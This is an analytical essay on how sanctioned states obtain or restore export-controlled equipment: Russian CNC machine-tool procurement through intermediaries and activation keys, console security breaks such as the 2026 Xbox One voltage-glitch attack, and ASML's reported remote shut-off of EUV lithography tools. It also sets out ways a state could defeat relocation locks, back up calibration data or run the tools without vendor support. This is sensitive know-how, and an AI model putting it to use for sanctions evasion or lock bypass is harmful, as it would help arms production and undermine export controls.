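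The first machine came about seven months after the seizure, in a factory its owner had deliberately shut down. This is one of the few cases with known dates in which a state restarted a vendor's equipment without the vendor. It was not a very demanding case, because the state got trained workers along with the building, and the plant may have had parts left over from before the war. One machine is also far from steady production. There is no report that the plant's own equipment was locked.

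New machines from DMG MORI's other factories may still be reaching Russia. Militarnyi's *Turkish Intermediaries Facilitate Supply of European Machine Tools to Russia’s Defense Industry* reports that in 2026 a Turkish intermediary told journalists posing as managers of a Russian company that he could supply machines from its Polish plant. He said this would be difficult but possible, and that such deals had happened before. He was trying to win an order, so he had a reason to sound confident. DMG MORI and the Polish plant again replied that they could not rule out illegal exports by third parties.

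### What has arrived since the invasion

Machine tools have kept reaching Russia during the war. IStories' *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* (2024) found at least 6.4 billion rubles' worth of computer-controlled machines and components in customs data for 2023. The real total was probably much higher, because goods that enter through neighbouring countries in Russia's customs union leave few records.

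Shipments to Russia of machines and parts from the Japanese lathe maker Tsugami rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024, almost all of it new equipment, according to customs records cited in The Insider's *Yen don't stink*. METI investigated after a warning from Ukraine, according to Kyiv Independent's *Japan finds Russian military got banned machine tools through Chinese companies*. In August 2025 Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said the investigation had found that more than 300 Tsugami machines disappeared after their sale to seven Chinese companies and that about 30 of them had turned up in Russia, according to Militarnyi's *Japan Exposes Scheme to Supply Tsugami Machines to Russian Military-Industrial Complex*.

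Neither report says whether the 300 machines had relocation locks. If they did, the disappearance would not prove that the locks had failed, because a relocation lock disables a machine that has been moved but does not necessarily report its location to the maker. The missing machines could be locked and idle in a Russian warehouse or making shell parts. Tsugami also has a Chinese subsidiary, and a lathe built and sold in China never goes through Japanese export control. In StateWatch's *Lost machines Japanese Tsugami lathes forge weapons massively reaching Russian defense plants*, a supplier turns down a request for Japanese-made machines but offers any lathe from the Chinese subsidiary, without asking who the buyer is. If the subsidiary's machines have no locks, buying them would be an easy way to avoid the locks, but Tsugami's practice in China is not public.

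Other suppliers sell Chinese machines with foreign controllers. The Japanese company Fanuc and Germany's Siemens sell the controllers to Chinese machine builders. The finished machine counts as Chinese, and China has not joined the sanctions. StateWatch's *Chinese Wrapping, Western Filling* traces how a Russian distributor, Promoil, sells such machines to arms plants under the brand names SOLEX and STANZA. In a promotional video filmed at a customer's factory, sheets of paper covered the real manufacturers' logos. StateWatch identified two Chinese manufacturers and one Taiwanese manufacturer. The US sanctioned Promoil in 2023, and the company's net income rose sixfold that year.

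Buyers can get a new machine of this kind in under a year. Moiseienko's *How Banned Japanese CNC Machine Tools Secretly Flow Into Russia’s War Machine* describes a July 2025 offer of two Chinese lathes with Fanuc controllers to a Russian company that builds nuclear engines for ships. The lathes would cost about $470,000 in total, and production would take seven months and delivery another 40 to 60 days.

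Fanuc told Moiseienko that it had banned new business involving Russia since March 2022, and that it would stop working with any partner shown to have supplied the country. Siemens said it had delivered no sanctioned goods there, but acknowledged that some might arrive without its knowledge. Neither company mentioned a lock that would stop a controller from working in the wrong country. The relocation locks described in the Japanese rules are fitted to whole machines, and there is no sign that the Chinese builders use them, so the buyer in these sales probably has no lock to bypass either.

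### Dalkos and the activation keys

A new machine may also need an activation key, a code that the maker issues after delivery, before it will start. Kamil Galeev, who founded the research group Rhodus and has studied the machines in Russian missile plants, told IStories that makers often withhold these keys until the customer contacts them from the plant. The maker has to decide whether to believe the customer before issuing either an activation key or the relocation password needed to restart a machine after a move.

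In 2024, IStories also investigated how Russian plants get the keys. A reporter posing as a customer contacted Dalkos, a Russian company that advertised imported machinery on social media. An employee said that Dalkos arranged fictitious sales to a company in a neighbouring country. The maker checked the documents, and if it believed them, the intermediary bought the machine with its keys. Dalkos then took the machine to Russia and activated it at the customer's plant.

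The employee said Dalkos had imported equipment and components worth 4.5 billion rubles (about $50 million) in 2023 and had signed contracts for nearly three times as much in 2024. The 2023 figure is close to the company's reported revenue of about 4.4 billion rubles, so he probably did not invent it. IStories found makers of tanks, drones and air defence systems among the company's clients. Dalkos did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

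The lock in this case works as designed. The machine requires a valid key, and the maker issues one without knowing enough about its customer.

The employee also said that if the maker's specifications showed that a machine had location tracking, Dalkos would tell the customer at the start that it could not deliver the machine, because the maker would see it going to Russia and the activation would fail. This is probably the best public evidence that location controls do some good, because it comes from a supplier with a strong financial interest in selling the machine.

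Resellers are easier to deceive than makers. The Spanish dealer Vanto Machines sold a used machine made by the Swiss company Schaublin to a Turkish buyer, who arranged the transport himself. Vanto received confirmation that the machine had arrived in Turkey. According to Russian customs data, a Schaublin machine from a Spanish dealer entered Russia in March 2023. Vanto told IStories it suspected the Turkish client of making a false declaration in Vanto's name. If a used machine has no relocation lock, the maker has no part in a sale like this.

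### Has anyone broken a relocation lock?

There appears to be no first-hand public account of anyone defeating a relocation lock on a machine tool in a weapons plant by technical means, whether in court records, makers' statements, Nikkei's investigation, or Russian and Chinese sources. The claim that weapons programmes have "defeated" these locks therefore goes further than the evidence.

The closest thing to such an account comes from the Dalkos employee, who told the IStories reporter that some very rich clients had found specialists who could disable GPS trackers. The reporter then found a company that promised to do this for between half a million and a million rubles (roughly $5,600 to $11,200). But the employee's account was secondhand, the company was advertising its own service, and nobody showed the reporter a machine that had been locked and now worked.

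Disabling a tracker may also accomplish much less than defeating a lock. It keeps the maker from learning where the machine is, but a machine that has detected a move will still need its password before it runs.

The price of $11,200 or less is also suspicious, because the two lathes in the 2025 offer cost about $235,000 each. A supplier that could reliably make a tracked machine usable for that little would be unlikely to turn away orders because of the tracking. Perhaps the service works only on some models, or perhaps Dalkos didn't want to risk exposing the intermediary whose reputation it depended on. Either way, its refusal is better evidence than the advertisement, because refusing cost the company money.

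Some evidence also suggests that the locks work, although it comes from companies that sell them. In their 2021 request to METI, the Japanese makers described machines whose locks had tripped after an unauthorised move, leaving them unable to cut. DMG MORI would have little reason to fit more devices if it knew customers routinely bypassed them, unless it mainly wanted to reassure regulators.

Some weapons plants may have broken a relocation lock without it becoming public, since the plant would keep quiet and the maker might well do the same. Russia and China both have engineers at least as capable as the three researchers who got a Polish train running in under two months, but they have had so many easier ways to get machines that they may seldom have needed to try. The cases therefore don't show how long it takes to break a relocation lock, though they suggest that buyers avoid the work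 when they can get machines another way.

### What each way round costs the plant

Old machines often have no lock. Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* describes a company in Shenzhen offering Tsugami models from 2001 and 2005, which predate Japan's rules on relocation devices. An expert associated with Tsugami estimated that more than half of the 200,000 machines Tsugami had delivered worldwide went to Chinese companies, so the supply is large. An analyst at the research group C4ADS also found brokers in third countries buying used machines from resellers abroad for Russian customers (Maggard, 2024).

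The plant loses precision as a result, because the moving parts of a machine tool wear. The head of one Russian importer told IStories that his machines had spent five to ten years in engineering plants and could no longer meet the arms industry's standards. He was defending his company against suspicion that it supplied that industry, so he may have exaggerated. A worn machine can still make simple parts, and a plant can overhaul it or reserve its best machines for difficult work.

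Russian plants that bought machine tools before 2022 have mainly lost access to servicing. Kalashnikov reported difficulties with the supply, maintenance and servicing of its equipment in 2022, after sanctions began. It responded by building more of its own machine tools, aiming for 100 in 2022 and 160 in 2023. Its plants had traditionally preferred Western machines, so the replacements are probably not as good.

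Replacing the controller leaves the lock in place but unable to stop the machine. The machine is less accurate until the plant rebuilds the corrections for its geometry. No weapons plant is publicly known to have done this to a locked machine. Buying a complete Chinese machine with a Fanuc or Siemens controller is easier because the builder has already matched the two, though the machine may be less precise. IStories wrote in 2024 that Chinese machines did not meet the standard Russian arms makers required, but by 2025 Promoil was offering large numbers of them in its catalogue. Either the machines had improved or the plants had lowered their requirements.

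A plant that deceives the vendor loses the least precision, because it gets a new machine with the maker's own controller and software and only has to install and align it properly. But it can't call the maker directly when something breaks. At Dalkos, the customer reports a fault to the supplier, which passes it to the intermediary, which contacts the maker in its own name. This is slow, and the maker can't send a technician to a factory where the machine is not supposed to be. DMG MORI also inspects machines when it services them, so each request risks exposing the deception. A plant may therefore put off asking for help and let the machine drift out of adjustment.

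The plant also has to keep deceiving the maker. If the machine has a relocation lock, the plant needs another password each time it moves the machine, for instance away from Ukrainian drones. A maker that learns the truth can refuse the password and stop supplying parts, but it would need a remote shut-off to stop a machine that stays put. Galeev told IStories that a huge number of makers have real-time access to their equipment, and that the critical moment for Russia's machines would come with an attack on their software. No maker appears to have said publicly that it has used this access to stop a machine in a Russian arms plant.

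## Game consoles: how long stronger locks have lasted

The industrial locks that outsiders are known to have broken were weak. Three researchers restarted a Polish train by changing a few stored values, and Sick Codes got past the dealer check on a display he had bought on eBay. Neither lock's designer seems to have expected an owner with a soldering iron and months to spare. A forecast based only on such cases would predict breaks too early. Publication adds to the bias, because researchers give talks about the locks they break but usually tell nobody about the ones they give up on.

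Game consoles help to correct this, even though they are consumer products, because their makers expect owners to attack them. *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of a security conference by the firmware consultancy 3mdeb, explains that companies sell consoles for less than they cost to build and earn the money back on games, so piracy can threaten the whole business. Launch dates are public, and hobbyists who break a console usually announce it.

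### From three months to 26 years

The first Xbox's security failed soon after the console's release in 2001. It relied heavily on a 512-byte startup program hidden in one of the console's chips. The hardware researcher Andrew "bunnie" Huang extracted that program within three months of the launch, according to RET2's *JTAG hacking the original Xbox 2023* (2023).

The Nintendo Switch came out in 2017. In a conference talk, *The Power of Physical Access*, Trent (2019) described the "devastating capabilities" that hobbyists had developed for it in under two years. He argued that protections against someone who has physical access to the device always fail, even when the attacker has almost no money.

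In September 2026, a hobbyist defeated a security chip in Sony's PlayStation 2, which was released 26 years earlier. But the work itself took four years, according to *Modder Finally Defeats Sony's Legendary 26-Year-Old PS2 Security Chip* (Leong, 2026).

Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and the first public break of its startup program came in March 2026, as Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* describes.

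| Console | Launch | Time from launch to public break | Time the successful attackers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 2001 | under 3 months | under 3 months |
| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | under 2 years | under 2 years |
| Xbox One (2013 model) | November 2013 | 12 years 4 months | about 2 years |
| PlayStation 2 (one security chip) | 2000 | 26 years | 4 years |

The last two columns differ so much for the Xbox One and the PlayStation 2 because calendar time may include years when nobody capable was trying. A government that needs its machines back would start at once, so the last column is the better guide. It still understates how hard the locks are to break, because it leaves out everyone who tried earlier and failed.

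### What Microsoft assumed about the owner

Tony Chen worked on Xbox security from 2011 and helped design the Xbox One with the chipmaker AMD, according to Microsoft's staff profile, *Tony Chen*. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about that design, Chen (2019) said people had modified every earlier console to run pirated games. If so, pirates had found a way around the PlayStation 2's chip long before anyone defeated it. Chen claimed that the trend had ended, since the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had each lasted almost six years.

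His team treated the owner as the attacker. PC security protects the owner from outsiders, but a console's owner may want to cheat or copy games. According to 3mdeb's account of the talk, the team assumed the owner could connect equipment to every pin on the circuit board and imitate any component, so they trusted only the main chip. Because anything the chip read from storage or memory might be forged, the chip had to check it or keep it encrypted.

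The design also dealt with two weaknesses that Medam and Bruce list for vehicles. An attacker who extracts keys from a running machine gets little, because each key is available only during the startup stage that needs it. The attacker also can't return to an older software version with a known flaw, because the chip permanently records which versions to reject.

RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of the talk that announced the break, describes every layer of software as "disposable" except the startup program fixed in the chip, which is the console's hardware root of trust. If someone broke one version of a disposable layer, Microsoft could replace it, and the break would not help with the next version. Microsoft kept the startup program very small and designed it to withstand repeated physical attacks.

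According to 3mdeb, the team wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. This makes sense against a pirate, who gains nothing by spending $800 to avoid paying $600. 3mdeb adds that some attacks on the silicon would get through almost any protection, but that the design assumed nobody would spend thousands of dollars on the tools chip manufacturers use. A state with its own chip industry already has such tools. The Xbox One's twelve years therefore show how well the design held up against people on a hobbyist's budget, and Microsoft never claimed more than that.

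3mdeb's account is imprecise in places. It describes a group that bought several Xboxes and scraped a chip away layer by layer to find where to drill, and implies that the group broke the Xbox One this way. But Chen wrote in his abstract that nobody had cracked that console to enable piracy or cheating. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News connects a drilling attack with the Xbox 360, the previous model, so Chen was probably explaining what his team had learned from that attack.

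Microsoft was also more ambitious than Deere, which had said that no manufacturer is immune to such attacks. *Hardening With Hardware*, a set of Microsoft slides (Weston, 2018), quotes an old security rule that a computer is no longer yours once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it, and adds that Microsoft aspires to do more. Dave Weston, then Microsoft's director of operating system security, later called the Xbox One "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", according to OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever"*.

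### What the 2026 break required

Security researcher Markus Gaasedelen announced the break at RE//verse, a reverse-engineering conference. He used voltage glitching, which briefly disturbs a chip's power supply so that the chip makes a mistake during startup.

A contributor to an earlier exploit wrote on Hacker News that it hardly counted as a proper hack, because it never reached the system that controls the rest of the console. Gaasedelen's attack gives control from the first program the console runs onwards. Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived Xbox One receives its first major hack* (2026) explains that Microsoft can't repair the flaw with an update.

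He started in early 2024 and had never attempted this kind of attack before, according to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a blog's retelling of his talk. He was already known, though, for his work on the first Xbox. Microsoft had disabled the connections that engineers normally use to watch a chip start up, so he had to work out from outside what the chip was doing. Jacobs reports in *Hacker unveils exploit that cracks the "unbreakable" Xbox One* that he built his own instruments for this.

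Most of the remaining work was repetition. Gaasedelen's equipment restarted the console automatically, in campaigns that ran from about 100,000 attempts into the millions, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*. The CyberSec Guru reports that this wore out several storage chips, and that Gaasedelen used AI extensively to write emulators, programs that imitate parts of the console, so that he could simulate attacks without a large collection of test hardware.

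Semiconductor Engineering describes such an attack as far beyond most development teams. The article argues for more testing of this kind, so it may emphasise the difficulty, but the two years of work and the home-made instruments support that assessment.

Repeating the attack is much easier and takes a few cheap parts and some soldering. In Gaasedelen's setup it succeeded within 1 to 30 minutes, according to The CyberSec Guru. The jailbreak of Deere's display also became far quicker after the first unit. The parts presumably cost far less than $600, so the 2013 Xbox One no longer meets Microsoft's own standard. That hardly matters to Microsoft now, because, as a Hacker News commenter pointed out, the company had stopped making the console about four years earlier and the lock had prevented piracy on it for its whole commercial life.

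Most owners can't do much with the break yet, because someone still has to write convenient software that uses it. Repairers may benefit sooner. The Xbox One pairs its disc drive with the main circuit board, much as Deere pairs parts with a tractor. The CyberSec Guru expects the break to let people fit a replacement drive without moving the old drive's electronics into it.

### Later models

According to The CyberSec Guru, the attack so far works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S or Xbox One X. By the end of 2014 Microsoft had switched on sensors in the chip that detect this kind of disturbance. Later consoles also split the security work between two processors. Weston's slides list protection against such attacks as a feature of the Xbox One X.

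A Hacker News commenter who had followed the talk wrote that the first consoles shipped before the sensors were quite ready. If so, those consoles had a weaker lock because of the production schedule, and no update could strengthen it.

It is less certain that the later hardware is safe. Gaasedelen suspects that the circuit that reads the sensors could be vulnerable, but he has no plans to test this. The only evidence of its safety so far is that no one has published a break, but the people most likely to try have had the easier 2013 model to work on.

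Hardware revisions also help a console maker more than they would help the maker of a machine that stays in use for decades. Microsoft could improve the next batch and wait for the old consoles to go out of use, but a vendor in a dispute with a government has to rely on the chips in the machines that government already holds.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Console hackers are mostly hobbyists, and Gaasedelen worked on the problem for two years without the kind of laboratory a chip manufacturer has. A state could have several teams try different approaches at once and pay for attacks on the silicon, which Chen's team left out of its assumptions. This would probably shorten the time to a first break, though some steps have to be done in order, whatever the budget.

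Consoles are cheap and plentiful. Commenters on Hacker News mention used Xbox Ones for $30 to $50. Someone who ruins one can buy another the same day, whereas the researchers in Poland had two spare train computers and damaged both. A state with a few dozen locked machines may have few controllers it can risk losing.

The time a controller takes to restart could matter as much. A million attempts take less than 12 days at one a second, but almost two years at one a minute, unless the team has spare controllers to run in parallel. An industrial controller on a bench may restart quickly, but if it cannot start without the rest of the machine, the team has to simulate the machine first.

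It is harder to judge how motivated people were to break the Xbox One's lock. Microsoft offered a developer mode that let owners run their own programs, and many people used it to run emulators of older consoles. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* notes that parts of the community saw hacking the console as unnecessary for this reason. According to one Hacker News commenter, a Microsoft developer had said in a talk that the company offered the mode deliberately to separate hobbyists who wanted to run their own software from pirates who might have used the hobbyists' work. Others in the thread thought few people cared about hacking the console because most of its games were also on PCs.

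One commenter there disagreed, arguing that the Xbox One had sold well and that breaking any Microsoft product earns a hacker respect. Another complained that developer mode restricted memory and excluded consoles that Microsoft had banned from its online service, so some owners still had a reason to want more than it offered. The lock was clearly strong, but it probably lasted twelve years partly because hackers lacked interest in breaking it. A government whose chip production had stopped would have that interest, and a vendor could hardly satisfy it by offering a developer mode.

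AI may also make the older figures less useful. In October 2026 hackers reportedly jailbroke the Nintendo Switch 2, about 16 months after its launch, with help from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Mirchandani (2026) stresses in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* that the result has limits and is not a one-click hack. The first Switch was hacked in under two years without such help, so the Switch 2 case is weak evidence that AI speeds up jailbreaking. Gaasedelen's emulators suggest more specifically that AI can save the months a researcher would otherwise spend building tools, though it can't supply more spare controllers.

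Even if the comparison were perfect, console break times would indicate only how long a first or a repeatable break takes on an industrial machine. They do not include any further work needed to restore production, because a console needs no calibration and is fully usable as soon as its new software runs.

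## Lithography tools: the reported shut-off and what lies behind it

ASML has reportedly told the Dutch government that it can stop its most advanced lithography tools remotely. Unlike a console, a lithography tool also needs a lot of support from its maker, including spare parts, repairs and data about that particular machine. A state that bypassed the shut-off would still have to manage without this support.

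### What the tool does and why only ASML sells it

A lithography tool prints a chip's circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer by projecting it from a plate called a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, which changes chemically where the light falls. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools use light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools use 13.5 nanometres.

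Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. A laser makes the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, according to Blaze Media's *It's not the next Jason Bourne flick*. Only the German company Zeiss can make the mirrors smooth enough. In their book *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld*, Bloomberg reporters Baazil and Koc (2025) explain that if one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high.

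An EUV tool weighs about 180 tonnes and has more than 100,000 specialised parts from hundreds of companies. In 2024 it cost more than €200 million. The newest version, High NA, prints finer detail and costs about €350 million. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel mass-produces some of its processors with High NA tools.

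ASML's monopoly is largely the result of a long and expensive investment in EUV. Research on the technology began in the 1980s, and many American scientists doubted that it would work. Competitors preferred to refine older methods. In 2012 ASML persuaded its customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC to put €1.38 billion into a joint investment programme, and the next year it bought the light-source company Cymer. The first electronics made with EUV went on sale in 2019. Nikon and Canon, serious rivals in earlier generations of lithography, never caught up.

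### One report from unnamed sources

Most of what the public knows about the shut-off comes from a Bloomberg report of May 2024. According to the copy in the Bangkok Post, the Dutch government had asked ASML about the threat of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), based on the island, makes most of the world's advanced chips and is ASML's biggest EUV customer. Two people told Bloomberg, on condition of anonymity, that ASML had reassured officials it could disable TSMC's machines remotely.

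Bloomberg's sources also said that EUV tools need regular servicing and updates, and that ASML can force a shut-off as part of that work. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The Taipei Times (2024), which ran the story on 22 May, adds that the White House National Security Council and two US departments did not answer emails.

The reported shut-off applies only to EUV tools. ASML says it has never shipped one to China, where its customers use DUV tools. If China broke an agreement, the shut-off might not cover any ASML machines there.

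Bloomberg did not describe how the shut-off would work, and The Register found it unclear how ASML could disable equipment in a Taiwanese factory. ASML declined to discuss a kill switch with The Register but confirmed that its machines need a lot of maintenance. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) cited ASML's statement that its software "steers and controls" all its lithography systems and runs to millions of lines of code, and guessed that one of those lines might well contain a kill switch.

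"Disable" could mean at least two things. ASML may have built in a dedicated stop command and protected it against tampering, which would make it a vendor lock like those on tractors. Or its engineers may have only the remote access they need for maintenance, which they could use to turn a machine off or load software that doesn't work. In either case, an official who asked whether ASML could disable the machines would have been told "yes". But a stop that uses ordinary maintenance access might have no special protection, and the factory's own engineers might be able to reverse it.

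The people involved also had reasons to make the ability sound simple and certain. ASML depends on the Dutch government for export licences and would have wanted to calm it. The sources may have hoped to deter China, and heise online's *In case China invades Taiwan* suggested reading the publication partly as a warning to Beijing. None of this makes the claim false. A company that services complicated machines online can very probably stop them, though it is much less certain to be able to prevent their owners from restarting them.

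### What officials and ASML have said since

The closest thing to a government confirmation came on 23 May 2024, when a lawmaker asked Taiwan's new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about the report. Bloomberg News' *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024) quotes him as replying, "According to today's smart chip manufacturing technology, it can be done." He added that this was true of any machinery connected to the internet, and did not claim to know what ASML had built.

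Baazil and Koc nevertheless write that a Taiwanese minister later confirmed the kill switch. They repeat that ASML employees told Dutch officials they could stop the machine remotely, and they describe this as their own discovery, so their book isn't a second, independent source for the report. According to the book, though, the two reporters spoke to more than a hundred people and never relied on a single source for an important revelation.

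ASML did not cooperate with the book. In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), the company called statements in the book "highly inaccurate and damaging to our reputation". It objected specifically to claims that it had offered to act on a government's behalf or had knowingly broken an agreement with one.

In 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML he was concerned that one of its EUV tools had reached China, and ASML circulated a document in Washington to rebut this. The Straits Times' *US tells ASML it is concerned China may have top chip tool*, a Bloomberg story from June, quotes the document as saying that ASML automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV tools. ASML counted 314 tools in operation and 26 decommissioned, and said that customers could not move one without its involvement.

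The document shows that ASML expects its EUV tools to stay connected and would notice if one went offline, so a state that disconnected a tool to block a stop command would reveal what it was doing. But Bloomberg's account mentions only detection, which doesn't establish that ASML can stop a machine remotely. ASML apparently didn't argue that a stolen tool would be useless because it could switch the tool off. This is slight evidence against a strong lock, though ASML may have wanted to avoid alarming its customers.

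The Dutch government has not settled the matter. On 10 July 2026 the trade minister answered parliamentary questions about the American allegation. He wrote in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026) that the cabinet does not publicly discuss the content of its contacts with individual companies. That policy would cover any assurance about a shut-off.

Other outlets changed the 2024 story when they retold it, although they all cited Bloomberg. Techzine's *ASML chip machines can be remotely disabled* applied the shut-off to High NA tools, and heise online wrote that ASML had reassured the US government. Data Center Dynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines* reported that ASML had installed a switch and simulated an invasion, but Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government ran the simulations. An AI-generated summary from the OECD's *ASML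 Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* (2024) called the shut-off an "AI-enabled capability".

The most misleading change to Bloomberg's report may be the Tom's Hardware headline *TSMC's EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct*. Self-destruction would ruin the machine, but Bloomberg's sources described only a shut-off, which could leave everything inside intact.

### What a running tool needs from ASML

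A factory that uses lithography tools needs permission to run them, working control software, any licences the software checks for, calibration data, diagnostics, spare parts and people who can do repairs. A bypass like the one that worked on the Polish trains would restore only some of these.

Such a bypass would help most with control software. The software is already in the machine, so an attacker who defeats the check can use the program again, unless the shut-off deleted something. Some customers already have part of the access they would need. Bloomberg reports that ASML offers joint service contracts under which clients such as TSMC do some routine maintenance and can get into their own machines' system. A state whose factories had such contracts would start well ahead of the researchers in Poland, who had no documentation for the train's computer.

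The same goes for a licence that unlocks a function already in the software, since removing the licence check restores the function. But bypassing a lock cannot supply updates that ASML has not sent, so a machine cut off from ASML keeps every fault its software had when it was cut off.

At nanometre precision no two machines are identical, so calibration data from one tool would not be right for another. If the shut-off leaves this data intact, a machine with a defeated lock should at first print as accurately as before. It will not stay accurate for long, because parts wear and their replacements differ slightly from the originals. Someone then has to measure the machine again and calculate new corrections. If recalibration requires ASML's own software, the machine's holder needs that software too.

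Copied ASML software might restore some of a chip factory's diagnostic tools, much as cracked dealer software helped farmers. DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) cites a 2018 US court ruling that a competitor set up by former staff had already stolen some of the company's secrets. But ASML monitors its EUV machines online, as The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports, so it can compare a fault on one machine with the behaviour of hundreds of others. A factory with copied software and a few dozen machines would have far fewer to compare.

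A state that bypassed the software lock on an EUV tool would still need spare parts. Bloomberg's sources said that these tools need so much upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's parts. They did not say whether "quickly" meant days or months, which makes a large difference to a state planning a breakout. The Economist adds that ASML's engineers handle the components the company ships to customers' factories, which suggests that customers may not be used to fitting all of them. A state could take parts from some tools to keep others running, but it would lose the use of each tool it stripped.

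ASML's engineers are just as hard to replace. The company argues that its EUV tools need constant servicing, and that it is close to impossible for anyone to operate one without its knowledge. It was defending itself against an accusation, so it had good reason to emphasise how dependent its customers are. But the vendor of a machine with so many parts from so many suppliers probably knows things that no manual contains.

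The factory's own engineers matter too. Baazil and Koc report plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers during an invasion so that China could not put them to work. They also report that people in the Pentagon had discussed blowing up the factories. Governments that fully trusted the remote shut-off would have little need for either measure. In a breakout, however, there would be no invader, so nobody would be evacuated. The engineers who already ran the tools would still be there and would work for the state or for companies under its control.

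### Three ways to stop a tool

A remote shut-off could take at least three forms, and Bloomberg's report doesn't rule out any of them.

A reversible stop stores a record in the machine that keeps its controllers from running it, but leaves the software and data in place. To restart the machine, the holder has to change the record, alter the check that reads it or replace the controller that performs the check. In the Polish case, changing a few stored values was enough to get the train running because nothing else was missing. The harvesters stolen from Melitopol were probably in a similar state. A vendor has good reason to prefer this design, because it can put a €200 million tool back to work if it stopped the tool by mistake or the political crisis passes.

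An expiring permission would eventually stop even a disconnected tool. Changing a stored value might restart it, but only until the next expiry. To keep it running, the attacker has to forge every renewal or get the machine to run an altered program. Removing the date-based lock on the Polish train 31WE-015 would likewise have required changing the program, not just stored data.

An expiry date would surprise a state less than a shut-off command, though. A state that knew its permissions lasted thirty days could start working to bypass the check long before it broke an agreement, while every machine was still running and available for comparison. Customers would also dislike the arrangement, since a broken connection or a disputed invoice could stop their production. This is a reason to doubt that ASML uses short permissions on machines that cost so much when idle.

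Erasure would be worse for the holder than either. Suppose ASML sends a command that deletes a tool's calibration data. A team could then defeat every check in the machine and still have a tool that starts normally and loads wafers but prints the patterns in the wrong place. The team would have to restore a copy of the data or measure the machine again. If ASML keeps its own copy, it can reverse the erasure, but the holder can't. Encrypting the data with a key that only ASML has would have the same effect.

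The closest parallel in the tractor case to a lithography tool's missing data is the payload file for a replacement part, which a jailbroken display doesn't supply. Someone could obtain that file and share it with other farmers, but the lithography data is specific to one machine, so a leak from another customer would be of little use.

The best protection against erasure is a backup made while the tool still works. A state planning a breakout could try to make one if its engineers can read the data. The backup would slowly become less accurate as parts wore out or the factory replaced them, so the engineers would have to keep renewing it without alerting ASML, which monitors the machine.

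The bypass times from the tractor and train cases apply only to a reversible stop, because those machines were complete and the attacker only had to get them to accept commands. If the permission expires, those times are at best a lower limit on the time needed to get past the permission check. If the calibration data is gone, they leave out the work of replacing it, which may be the longest part of the job.

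### Tools with less support in China and Russia

Chinese companies' use of ASML's older DUV tools offers some evidence of how a factory copes with limited help from its vendors. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone whose chips were made with older ASML tools and equipment from two American suppliers, according to Bloomberg. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC use multi-patterning, in which a DUV tool builds up one fine pattern in several passes. The Economist reports that they have used this method to make chips that manufacturers elsewhere had made only with EUV, although it costs more and produces more errors.

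This shows how much a skilled factory can get out of a DUV tool, but not that it can do so without ASML. The Netherlands tightened its controls on advanced DUV tools in September 2023, and later that year it partly revoked a licence for two models bound for China. In 2024 the government told the lower house of parliament that the wider licence requirement would also cover services and specific spare parts for less advanced equipment. Such work can still go ahead with a licence, and in June 2026 the Netherlands still had not barred its engineers from maintaining and repairing equipment already in China, according to The Straits Times.

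In November 2025 ASML answered questions from the Dutch current affairs programme Nieuwsuur (2025) about a list of parts and materials, saying they were older, generic items that needed no licence. A state that lost ASML's help could probably find substitutes for items like these more easily than for a Zeiss mirror.

The United States restricts its companies and citizens from servicing equipment in China. Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials, three American makers of other chipmaking equipment, have complained that this puts them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. Chinese factories have still kept making advanced chips, which suggests that they can cope when some vendors' engineers leave, though how much output they lost is unclear. They also kept access to ASML's engineers, so the American restrictions are weak evidence of what would happen to a lithography tool without them.

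The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, could provide much better evidence. It would restrict servicing, spare parts and software support for the hundreds of DUV tools already in China. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt similar controls before the United States applied its own rules to their companies. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament on 15 June that under the bill, servicing could need a licence even for machines already delivered, and that officials would start from a presumption of refusal. Both chambers of Congress still had to consider the bill at that time, and its text could change.

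If Congress passed the bill in that form and ASML complied, many DUV tools would lose support at about the same time without any remote shut-off. Their output over the following months would show how much of a vendor's power comes from service alone. But the factories have had plenty of warning, and a factory that has spent a year collecting parts and training its staff will keep running longer than one whose vendor withdraws without notice. Senior US officials also told Bloomberg that ASML had been giving the Chinese company SwaySure technical support that helped it become more resilient to American rules. They gave no details, and SwaySure did not comment.

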